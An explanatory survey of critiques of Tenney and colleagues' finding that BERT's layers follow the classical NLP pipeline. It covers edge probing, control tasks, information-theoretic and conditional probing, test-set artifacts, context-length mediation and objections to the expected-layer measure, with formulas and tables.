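# Critiques and re-examinations of Ian Tenney's BERT pipeline and edge probing findings

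## The original finding and how it was measured

BERT is a neural network that represents each word of a text as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced it at Google in *BERT* (2018), and it set new records on eleven language-processing tasks. A year later, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that its layers encode linguistic information in order, with parts of speech in the lower layers, then syntax, then meaning, and coreference last. Older language software ran its stages in roughly the same order, but nobody had built that order into BERT. Niu, Lu and Penn described this account as "widely accepted" in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), but disputed it.

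### BERT and the pipeline

BERT begins with a fixed vector for each token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of 30,000. Layer 0 refers to these starting vectors, which contain no information about neighboring words. Each later layer in turn updates every token's vector with some information from the tokens to its left and right, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

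Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, using two tasks that involved no grammatical labels. For the first, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the network to predict the originals from context. For the second, they trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source, which was true of half the pairs.

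Each stage of the classical NLP pipeline involves one kind of label. One sentence from the probing data is "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand."

- Part-of-speech tagging marks "brand" as a noun.
- Parsing finds the sentence's structure. Constituent labeling marks "is a global brand" as a verb phrase, and dependency labeling marks "thing" as the subject of the first "is".
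- Named entity labeling marks "Disney" as an organization.
- Semantic role labeling says what part a phrase plays in relation to a verb, here "The important thing about Disney" in relation to "is".
- Coreference links "it" to "Disney".

It is debatable how classical this sequence was. Niu and colleagues point out that the pioneers of machine translation tried to preserve ambiguity through every level of analysis. A stricter pipeline view appeared only around 1980, and its proponents soon softened it.

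### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced edge probing in an earlier paper, *What do you learn from context?* (2019), to find out what information context-dependent word vectors hold that ordinary word vectors do not. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a probe on its output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label from a model's internal vectors.

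In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors of one or two spans of words and must predict their label or relation. For semantic roles, one span is the verb and the other is the phrase whose role is being predicted. The probe reduces each vector to 256 numbers, combines the vectors within each span by a learned weighted sum, and passes the result through a small two-layer network that gives each possible label its own probability. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the surrounding words must come from the span vectors.

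The spans come from human annotation. A probe for constituents labels phrases without having to find them, which makes the task easier than full parsing. Tenney, Xia and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with those of full parsers. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the probe predicts), on a scale from 0 to 100.

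Their eight tasks are the six labeling tasks in the list above and two more that test meaning. Semantic proto-role labeling assigns finer properties to a verb's participants, such as whether someone who endorses a strategy is aware of doing so. Relation classification identifies the relation between two things, such as cause and effect between "pressure" and "burst". The datasets differ greatly in size, with about 1.9 million training labels for constituents and 6,900 for relations. Two of the tasks use a second dataset. The second coreference dataset consists of Winograd sentences, which contain a pronoun whose referent cannot be resolved by grammar alone.

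To separate the effect of context from what a word gives away by itself, the team trained the same probe on context-free word vectors. For BERT-large the scores were:

| Task | Word vectors only | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
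| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles (first dataset) | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles (second dataset) | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

Tenney, Xia and colleagues concluded that context helps mostly with syntax and comparatively little with semantics. The clearest evidence comes from ELMo, an older network that they also tested. Context added 15.4 points on constituents and 13.6 on dependencies, but only 4.7 and 1.0 on the two proto-role datasets, and it lowered the Winograd coreference score by 0.8 points. Semantic roles showed the same pattern, with a gain of 19.0 points for core roles, which follow syntax closely, and 8.8 for roles such as purpose or cause.

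BERT-large fits the summary less well. Its gain on ordinary coreference slightly exceeds its gain on dependencies, and its largest gain is on relations, supposedly a semantic task. However, relations can be partly identified from the words in a sentence, regardless of their order. For example, "caused" strongly suggests a cause-and-effect relation wherever it appears. When the team gave ELMo's word-vector probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70% of the full network's improvement.

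Further baselines on ELMo show how much of a probe's score can be achieved without learned grammar. A version with random weights above the word vectors clearly outscored the word vectors alone, and training accounted for just over 70% of the full network's gain over them. A simple filter covering two neighbors on each side closed 79% of the gap between the word vectors and the full network. Long-range information also mattered. The full network's dependency scores were only 7 points lower for words eight tokens further apart than for adjacent words, while scores for the filters and the random version dropped quickly with distance.

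Probes scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when they used a blend of all layers instead of the top layer joined to the word vectors. The team took this to mean that the most relevant information is in the intermediate layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick then set out to measure which layers those are and whether they differ from task to task.

### Locating a task in the layers

They used two methods. One trains a single probe per task on a weighted sum of all the layers. The weights are learned with the probe, and a softmax function keeps them positive and makes them sum to one. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, the probe's input is

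$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, $a_\tau$ is a list of learned numbers and $\gamma_\tau$ is an overall scale. The values $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are the mixing weights, and the average layer number under them is the center of gravity:

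$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

The other method, cumulative scoring, trains a series of probes. Probe $P^{(0)}$ has only layer 0, $P^{(1)}$ has layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The differential score is the change in F1 that one more layer brings:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

Averaging the layer numbers with these changes as weights gives the expected layer:

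$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{1\,\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2\,\Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + L\,\Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

In a hypothetical four-layer network, the probes for an easy task might score 80, 88, 90, 91 and 91 when they can use layers up to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The differential scores are then 8, 2, 1 and 0, and the expected layer is (1×8 + 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 11, or 1.36. A harder task with scores of 60, 64, 68, 74 and 76 has differential scores of 4, 4, 6 and 2, and an expected layer of 38/16, or 2.38.

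The sum starts at layer 1, so it excludes the 80 points that the easy task gets from word vectors alone. The expected layer also does not depend on the size of the total gain, so a task that improves by 1 point can have the same expected layer as one that improves by 20.

The two averages can differ because the expected layer depends on where the score first rises, while the center of gravity depends on which layers a probe uses when all are available. A later layer may carry the same information in a form that is easier to use. If the easy task's mixing weights for layers 0 to 4 were 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, its center of gravity would be 2.65, almost twice its expected layer.

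### The order of the tasks

For BERT-large, with its 24 layers, Tenney, Das and Pavlick obtained these averages:

| Task | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Named entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
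| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |

The expected layers rise almost steadily down the table. BERT-base gave a similar order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) later reproduced the BERT-base measurements in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, but they dispute that the order reflects a pipeline.

Niu and colleagues computed how closely each column follows the listed order of the tasks. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but 0.319 for the center of gravity, which is indistinguishable from chance with eight tasks. Six of the eight centers of gravity lie between 12.72 and 13.75, and equal weights on all 25 levels would give exactly 12. Much of the weak correlation comes from proto-roles and relations, neither of which is a stage of the classical pipeline. Without them the correlation rises to 0.87, but that figure rests on six tasks and is high mainly because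 parts of speech are at one end and coreference is at the other.

The methods also point to different layers. Most of the gains in score fall in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Niu and colleagues note that the largest single gain comes in layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers for all of them. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can label from shallow statistics, while harder examples need later layers. On that account, the expected layer of 9.47 for coreference is an average of a large early gain and many small later ones, and does not mean that coreference happens around layer 9.

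Named entities do not quite fit the headline order. The published abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) and the paper's poster both place them after parsing and before semantic roles. The sentence in the results that states the order omits them, as does a differently worded abstract on Google Research's website. This may be because, in the table, named entities (4.64) come before dependencies (5.69), one of the two tasks that "parsing" covers here.

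### Sentences that depart from the order

These figures are all averages over thousands of examples. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also examined individual, deliberately ambiguous sentences, recording which label the probe at each layer scored highest.

One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The early probes label "toronto" as a place. Between layers 3 and 7 the preferred label shifts to organization, which is correct because the word refers to a sports team. But the probes identify the semantic role of "toronto", as the thing smoked, by layer 2 or 3, so in this sentence semantic role labeling finishes before entity labeling, an earlier stage of the pipeline.

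In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "China Today" is the name of an organization. Probes on the early layers label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from date to organization in layers 4 and 5. The agent role, which marks who did the blacking out, appears only in layers 6 to 9. The pipeline predicts this late appearance, but the part-of-speech label is still changing while the entity label changes.

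Tenney and his colleagues interpret such cases as low-level decisions that BERT revises using higher-level information. The timing in the Toronto sentence is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because each label comes from a separately trained probe and nothing in the traces connects the early role label to the later change of entity type. Two chosen sentences also can't show how common such reversals are. The published abstract says the model "often" adjusts the pipeline, while the version on Google Research's website says it "occasionally" inverts the order.

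Tenney, Das and Pavlick described their work as exploratory and limited to one encoder, BERT. They also cautioned that finding a linguistic pattern in the layers does not show how the network uses it. Their formulas could not show this because they use only the probes' scores, not BERT's own predictions of missing words.

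## What a probe's accuracy says about BERT

The layer order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported rests entirely on probes' scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked what such scores measure. A probe learns its own weights from many labeled examples. If it labels parts of speech correctly, the vectors may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to work them out from something simpler in the vectors, such as which word each one stands for.

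### Control tasks

To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. A control task has the same inputs and label set as a linguistic task, but with a random label fixed for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. For part-of-speech tagging they proceeded as follows:

1. They took the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English with 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. For each word type they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
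3. They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its context.
4. They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
5. They subtracted its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its vector and memorizing its tag. It can only guess the tags of words absent from the training data. A second control task covered dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. The task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

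On the first context layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang obtained these accuracies:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(Their running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly blanks parts of the input.)

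Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on the random control task by 21.6. The two probes were thus almost equally accurate on the real task but had very different capacities to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed part-of-speech accuracy (97.2) but cut control accuracy to 80.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than they need to be. Tenney's edge probes may well be too large too, though Hewitt and Liang did not test them.

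Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first context layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe with a hidden layer showed the same reversal. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but their table has one exception, the bilinear probe on dependency edges (6.2 against 6.7).

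These results come from ELMo, a two-layer recurrent network, so they are only indirect evidence about BERT. If the same thing happens in BERT, part-of-speech scores might favor its lower layers partly because word identity is easy to read there. Tenney's cumulative probes are less vulnerable to this problem because they all include layer 0, which already supplies word identity, so a higher layer adds little to the score by supplying it again.

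Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe. They ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word, and on a copy of it with random weights. With the random weights, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as the probe.

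This is an argument against using selectivity to grade a probe by itself. It is a weaker argument against the comparison of ELMo's layers, because Hewitt and Liang already assume in their explanation that some vectors make memorizing easier than others.

Selectivity is still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses it to measure whether a probe can read a property, and reports negative values for dependency length and depth throughout the training of two models. These properties depend more on context than on the word, so a probe reads them less easily than a label fixed to the word. A negative value therefore does not show that syntactic information is missing. Selectivity is also a poor way to compare stages of the pipeline, because they differ in how far the word alone determines the label.

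### Probing as measuring information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between what the vectors encode and what the probe has learned. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $T$ and a vector $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

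where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, because it depends on the true probabilities of the labels. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$, and its average error on them, the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, satisfies

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

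The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones, $p$, and is never negative. Hence

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose a label carries 3 bits of uncertainty. If a probe reduces that to 1 bit, the vectors hold at least 2 bits of information about the label. If a better probe reduces it to 0.4 bits, they hold at least 2.6. The best probe gives the tightest bound regardless of the probe's size, so under this definition there is no reason to prefer a small or selective probe.

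Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. Preferring selective probes favors those that memorize poorly, even though memorizing facts about words is part of knowing a language.

Their definition has an awkward consequence. Assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Its vectors then identify the sentence, so some function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ recovers the sentence $S$ from them. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no calculation on some data can add information about a label. Applying it twice gives

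$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and so BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about parts of speech, or anything else, as the sentence itself.

The assumption is mild. There are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share a vector if we ignore computer rounding. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a similar result for models that, like GPT-2, read only from left to right. With probability one over the random starting weights, different texts give different vectors at the last token, and training preserves this. They also found no two texts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six models. The proof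 does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, but it makes the assumption more credible.

Pimentel and colleagues then measured how much multilingual BERT's vectors add to a baseline that ignores context, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. They tested eleven languages, and for every estimate they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for fastText in only five languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the total uncertainty in the tags. In Turkish the estimate for BERT was 4.2% lower. In theory it can't be lower, because BERT's vectors identify the word. The estimation errors are therefore about as large as many of the gains.

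For dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the label, in English. There, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty fastText left. Against a weaker baseline of word vectors that start out random, the gain in English was 19.9%.

Pimentel and colleagues do not apply their theorem to separate layers, but doing so has a consequence for Tenney's claim. From layer 1 onward, each vector depends on the whole sentence. If these vectors are all unique, each of these layers holds all the information the sentence has about every label, from parts of speech to coreference. Any difference between layers 3 and 9 then concerns extractability (how easily a given kind of probe can read a property), not whether the information is there.

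A perfect probe would score as well with layers 0 and 1 as with all 25 layers. The whole gain would then fall on layer 1, so the expected layer would be exactly 1 for every task and the tasks would have no order. The measured values are higher and differ between tasks only because real probes have limited power and training data.

### Information that a probe can use

Whether this refutes Tenney's claim depends on whether probing should measure mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that it should not. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information does not account for the computation needed to decrypt it. Replacing every sentence with a unique number would also preserve all the information, but the numbers would not be a useful representation of syntax. On this view,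 BERT does useful work, comparable to decryption, when it makes a property easier to extract.

They therefore use a measure of usable information that other researchers had introduced a year earlier. It limits the probe to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, for example linear ones, and takes the uncertainty that the best member of the family leaves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[r](y)\right]$$

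Here $Y$ is the label and $f[r](y)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to label $y$ given vector $r$. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the probe gains access to $R$. It equals mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, so later layers can have more of it than earlier ones.

Tenney's claim still holds in this form, but only for a particular family of probes. Edge probes gain usable information about parts of speech mostly from early layers, and about coreference from later layers as well. Another family of probes could give a different order. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and deliberately do not name a correct one.

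Conditional probing accounts for word identity when comparing layers. A layer might discard the word and keep only what context reveals about its part of speech. An ordinary probe would then do worse on that layer than on plain word vectors, since most words are unambiguous. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the word vectors alone and another on the word vectors joined to the layer, then takes the difference in their performance.

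Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT with a revised training procedure. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remain about each label, so lower is better.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layers 0 and 4 | Layers 0 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.161 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Dependencies | 1.468 | 0.627 | 0.746 | 0.593 | 0.682 |
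| Named entities | 0.391 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.164 | 0.185 |

When a probe sees only one layer, layer 12 looks clearly worse than layer 4 for parts of speech. The difference nearly vanishes when the probe also receives the word vectors. What the upper layers lose is mostly word identity, while the probe can still detect context's contribution to parts of speech in every layer up to the top. Adding the word vectors reduces but does not eliminate the decline for dependencies, and hardly changes it for named entities.

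By a rough calculation from these figures, adding layer 1 to a probe that already has the word vectors achieves about 85% of the best possible improvement for parts of speech, 81% for dependencies, 79% for named entities and 3% for sentiment, which concerns the whole sentence. This order fits a pipeline, but the first three results are so close together that they are weak evidence for separate stages among those tasks.

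Tenney's cumulative probes already resemble conditional probing, because each one includes layer 0. However, Hewitt and colleagues concatenate the layers, while Tenney's probes combine them in a weighted sum, so adding a layer can obscure information in the word vector from layer 0. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends conditional probing by pairing a baseline suited to the question with an upper limit, which it sets by estimating how well the full input could predict the property.

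### Repetition in the test data

A probe can also score high because of its test data. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge probing test sets for ten tasks, most of them from Tenney's work. They calculated the share of items that a probe could solve by lookup, because the same item appears in the training data with only one label. The table lists these shares next to Tenney's expected layers for BERT-large.

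| Task | Solvable by lookup (%) | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98.1 | 3.39 |
| Constituents | 45.0 | 3.79 |
| Named entities | 70.5 | 4.64 |
| Dependencies | 38.0 | 5.69 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 6.54 |
| Relations | 3.4 | 9.40 |
| Coreference | 36.6 | 9.47 |
| Proto-roles | 5.2 | 9.93 |

The more items lookup can solve, the earlier the expected layer tends to be, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between the two columns. This may be because a task that lookup mostly solves has few hard examples left for later layers to improve. The effect would have to be indirect, since layer 0 already supports lookup and the measure leaves out layer 0. With eight tasks, the correlation can't separate this explanation from others, such as that pairs of spans recur less often than single words and also need more context.

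Ray Choudhury and Kalra next removed the items solvable by lookup and compared BERT-base to a copy with random weights. The random copy lost more accuracy in 11 of the 17 test sets. On the OntoNotes part-of-speech data, a linear probe lost 15% of its accuracy with trained BERT and 72% with the random copy.

On the remaining items, a probe with one hidden layer scored 83.0 with trained BERT and 28.0 with the random copy for parts of speech, 80.6 and 42.4 for dependencies, and 80.3 and 51.1 for semantic roles. For ordinary coreference, where the labels were balanced but repeated items were kept, the scores were 85.9 and 73.1. This is good evidence that BERT's training makes linguistic properties easier to read, and that the high scores are not just memorization by the probe. Part of the gap comes from the selection, though, because it removed the items solvable by lookup, on which random vectors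 do best. The test also used only BERT's top layer, so it provides no evidence about the order of the layers.

### Categories without supplied labels

Tenney himself took part in a stricter test. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, looked for linguistic categories without telling the probe what they were. For named entities, the probe learned only to tell entities from other noun phrases. Internally it had 32 unnamed classes, and it combined their scores into a single yes-or-no answer:

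$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\right)$$

$x$ holds the features the probe computes from the spans, $W_i$ lists the learned weights for class $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Two extra training terms encouraged the probe to use many classes overall but only one for each example. Michael and colleagues then compared the classes with human labels. They followed Hewitt and Liang's advice on probe size, choosing the smallest hidden layer that kept at least 97% of the best performance.

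BERT-large's classes matched the human labels with scores of 0.70 for dates, 0.54 for organizations and 0.48 for people, on a scale from 0 to 1. ELMo's classes scored 0.81 for people but only 0.38 for dates. Neither network's classes picked out laws, languages or events. Both networks' classes separated small numbers, up to about seven, from large ones, whereas the human labels separate ordinals from cardinals.

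Overall agreement for BERT-large was 0.50 for entities, 0.35 for constituents, 0.24 for semantic roles and 0.19 for dependencies. An ordinary probe trained on the human labels reached 0.87 for entities and 0.84 for dependencies. Michael and colleagues describe their test as having "high specificity" but "low power", so a match is strong evidence that a category is present, but low agreement is only weak evidence that it is missing. Some of the disagreement on semantic roles arose because BERT's classes split the main roles more finely than the annotators did. The probes also blended all the layers, so they did not test the pipeline order.

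A probe can easily read a property from a network's vectors even if that property accounts for little of what they contain. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measure how much features account for with an encoding probe, a linear regression that reverses the usual direction and reconstructs the vectors from known features. They remove one group of features at a time and record how much less of the variation in the vectors the regression explains. In a speech model retrained to identify speakers, for example, a conventional probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

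For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues compared fastText word vectors with a group of syntactic features, including parts of speech, dependency labels and depth in the parse tree. Removing either group made the reconstruction worse, so word identity does not account for all of the syntactic information. Removing the word vectors made it worse by a larger amount at every layer, though how much larger depends partly on how rich each group of features is.

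## Whether the layers follow the order of the pipeline

Even if the expected layers measure more than a probe's memory, their order does not by itself show that BERT works from words through syntax to meaning. The tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are and in how evenly their scores improve across the layers, and either difference could produce a similar order.

### Distance between words

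Slobodkin and colleagues tested the effect of context length, the distance between the first and last word of the spans that a label concerns. For a named entity, this is the length of the name, and for a dependency, it is the distance between the two words. They treated context length as a mediator, meaning that the task influences the length, which in turn influences which layers help the probe. They used BERT-base and seven of Tenney's eight tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging because every span in it is a single word.

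They first computed the expected layer from short examples only. As they added longer ones, it rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. They then grouped the examples by context length and found that dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every group. But dependencies had a higher expected layer when they compared dependencies with context lengths of 9 or more to entities with context lengths of 3 to 5.

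Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Task | Expected layer, short spans | Expected layer, long spans | Share of short spans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 3 | 6 | 90% | 3.3 |
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 10% | 4.7 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier for both short and long spans, but 1.4 layers later on average, because most of them are long and long spans come later. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The averages assume that context improves the scores for short and long spans equally.

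To compare tasks fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both the same mix of lengths. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ and length ranges $c$, they calculated

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \left(E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\right) P(c \mid t_1)$$

This is the natural direct effect, the difference in expected layer that remains when both tasks have the lengths of $t_1$. In the invented example, it is one layer whichever task's lengths are used. In the real data, one gap between two tasks became more than 50 times larger but grew by only 1.24 layers, so it must have started near zero. Another gap shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers, and some pairs of tasks switched order.

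By choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 rankings of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible. The only ranking they list is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, named entities, coreference and proto-roles, in that order. It matches Tenney's order for BERT-large except for the position of named entities.

Their main example even supports the pipeline account. Tenney's averages for BERT-large put named entities before dependencies, but in BERT-base, dependencies come first within each range of lengths, as the pipeline predicts. Their second example also fits the pipeline, since constituents come before semantic roles in every range and the order reverses only under an artificial mix of lengths.

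Context length may also be part of the difference between the tasks. Coreference often links distant words, so it could depend on later layers because of that distance. It would then really come after tagging, but distance would explain the order better than a progression from syntax to meaning. Context length is also only a rough measure of the context BERT needs. In Tenney's example about Toronto, the span is one word, but the correct label depends on the rest of the sentence.

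### Depth and spread

Niu and colleagues question the expected layer itself. They correlated the order of the eight tasks with the center of gravity, the expected layer, and a third measure from Tenney's team, the unevenness of the gains. This third measure is 0 if a task's differential scores are equal across all layers, and it rises as the gains concentrate in a few.

| Measure | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value | Rough 95% interval |
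|---|---|---|---|
| Center of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.84 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Unevenness of gains | −0.869 | 0.005 | −0.98 to −0.42 |

(The intervals follow from a standard approximation for eight data points and do not come from Niu and colleagues.)

Tasks later in the pipeline thus have higher expected layers and more even gains. Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer confuses the two. It multiplies each gain by its layer number, so they compare it to torque, in which a small force far from the pivot counts as much as a large one nearby. If all 24 layers of BERT-large contributed equally, the expected layer would be

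$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 24}{24} = \frac{300}{24} = 12.5$$

A task whose gains were spread evenly across all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, the same as a task whose gains were split equally between layers 12 and 13. The highest value in Tenney's results is 9.93, so the evenly spread task would appear deeper than any task Tenney tested, even though it has no particular location.

Tenney's expected layers could arise even if no layer specialized in coreference. Suppose that each task makes part of its gain in layer 1 and the rest equally across all 24 layers. If the evenly spread part is 21% of the gain, the expected layer is 3.39, the value for parts of speech. If it is 74%, the expected layer is 9.47, the value for coreference. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the layers,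 with semantic information spread more evenly.

They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give only an order, and layer 8 is not meaningfully twice layer 4. Instead, they ranked each task's layers by gain and compared the ranking with depth. The rank correlations are all positive, from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations, so gains tend to shrink with depth in every task. These values still follow the order of the pipeline, with a correlation of −0.793 (p = 0.02), so the order does not depend on treating layer numbers as quantities.

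Niu and colleagues note that this correlation is weaker than the −0.869 for unevenness. With eight tasks, the difference is too small to favor either explanation. The alternative doesn't separate depth from spread either, since a task with almost equal gains would have a rank correlation near zero and look deep. Tenney and colleagues had already reported that syntactic information is concentrated in a few layers while semantic information is spread across the network. The remaining dispute is whether such a gradual process should be called a pipeline.

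### Weights for layers and words

Niu and colleagues also built a new probe, GridLoc, which gives weights to words as well as layers. It works as follows:

1. For each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens and gives each token a weight.
2. The weighted sum of the tokens gives one vector per layer.
3. A second set of weights, which the probe computes separately for each sentence, combines the layers.
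4. A classifier predicts the label from the result.

Tenney's mixing weights, in contrast, are the same for every sentence.

They ran GridLoc on BERT-base with ten sentence-level tasks from SentEval, a standard collection. Two tasks test surface features such as sentence length. Three are syntactic, such as finding the depth of the parse tree or detecting two swapped words. Five are nominally semantic, including the tense of the verb and whether the subject is singular or plural. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had used the same tasks in 2019 to argue that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntactic in the middle and semantic at the top.

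Niu and colleagues trained each probe with 20 random seeds and recorded the results after each of 30 passes through the data, giving 600 per task. They compared the most heavily weighted layer with the pipeline's order of surface, syntax, then semantics. The rank correlation was 0.503 across all the tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. Surface tasks favor lower layers, but syntax and semantics are hard to tell apart by layer.

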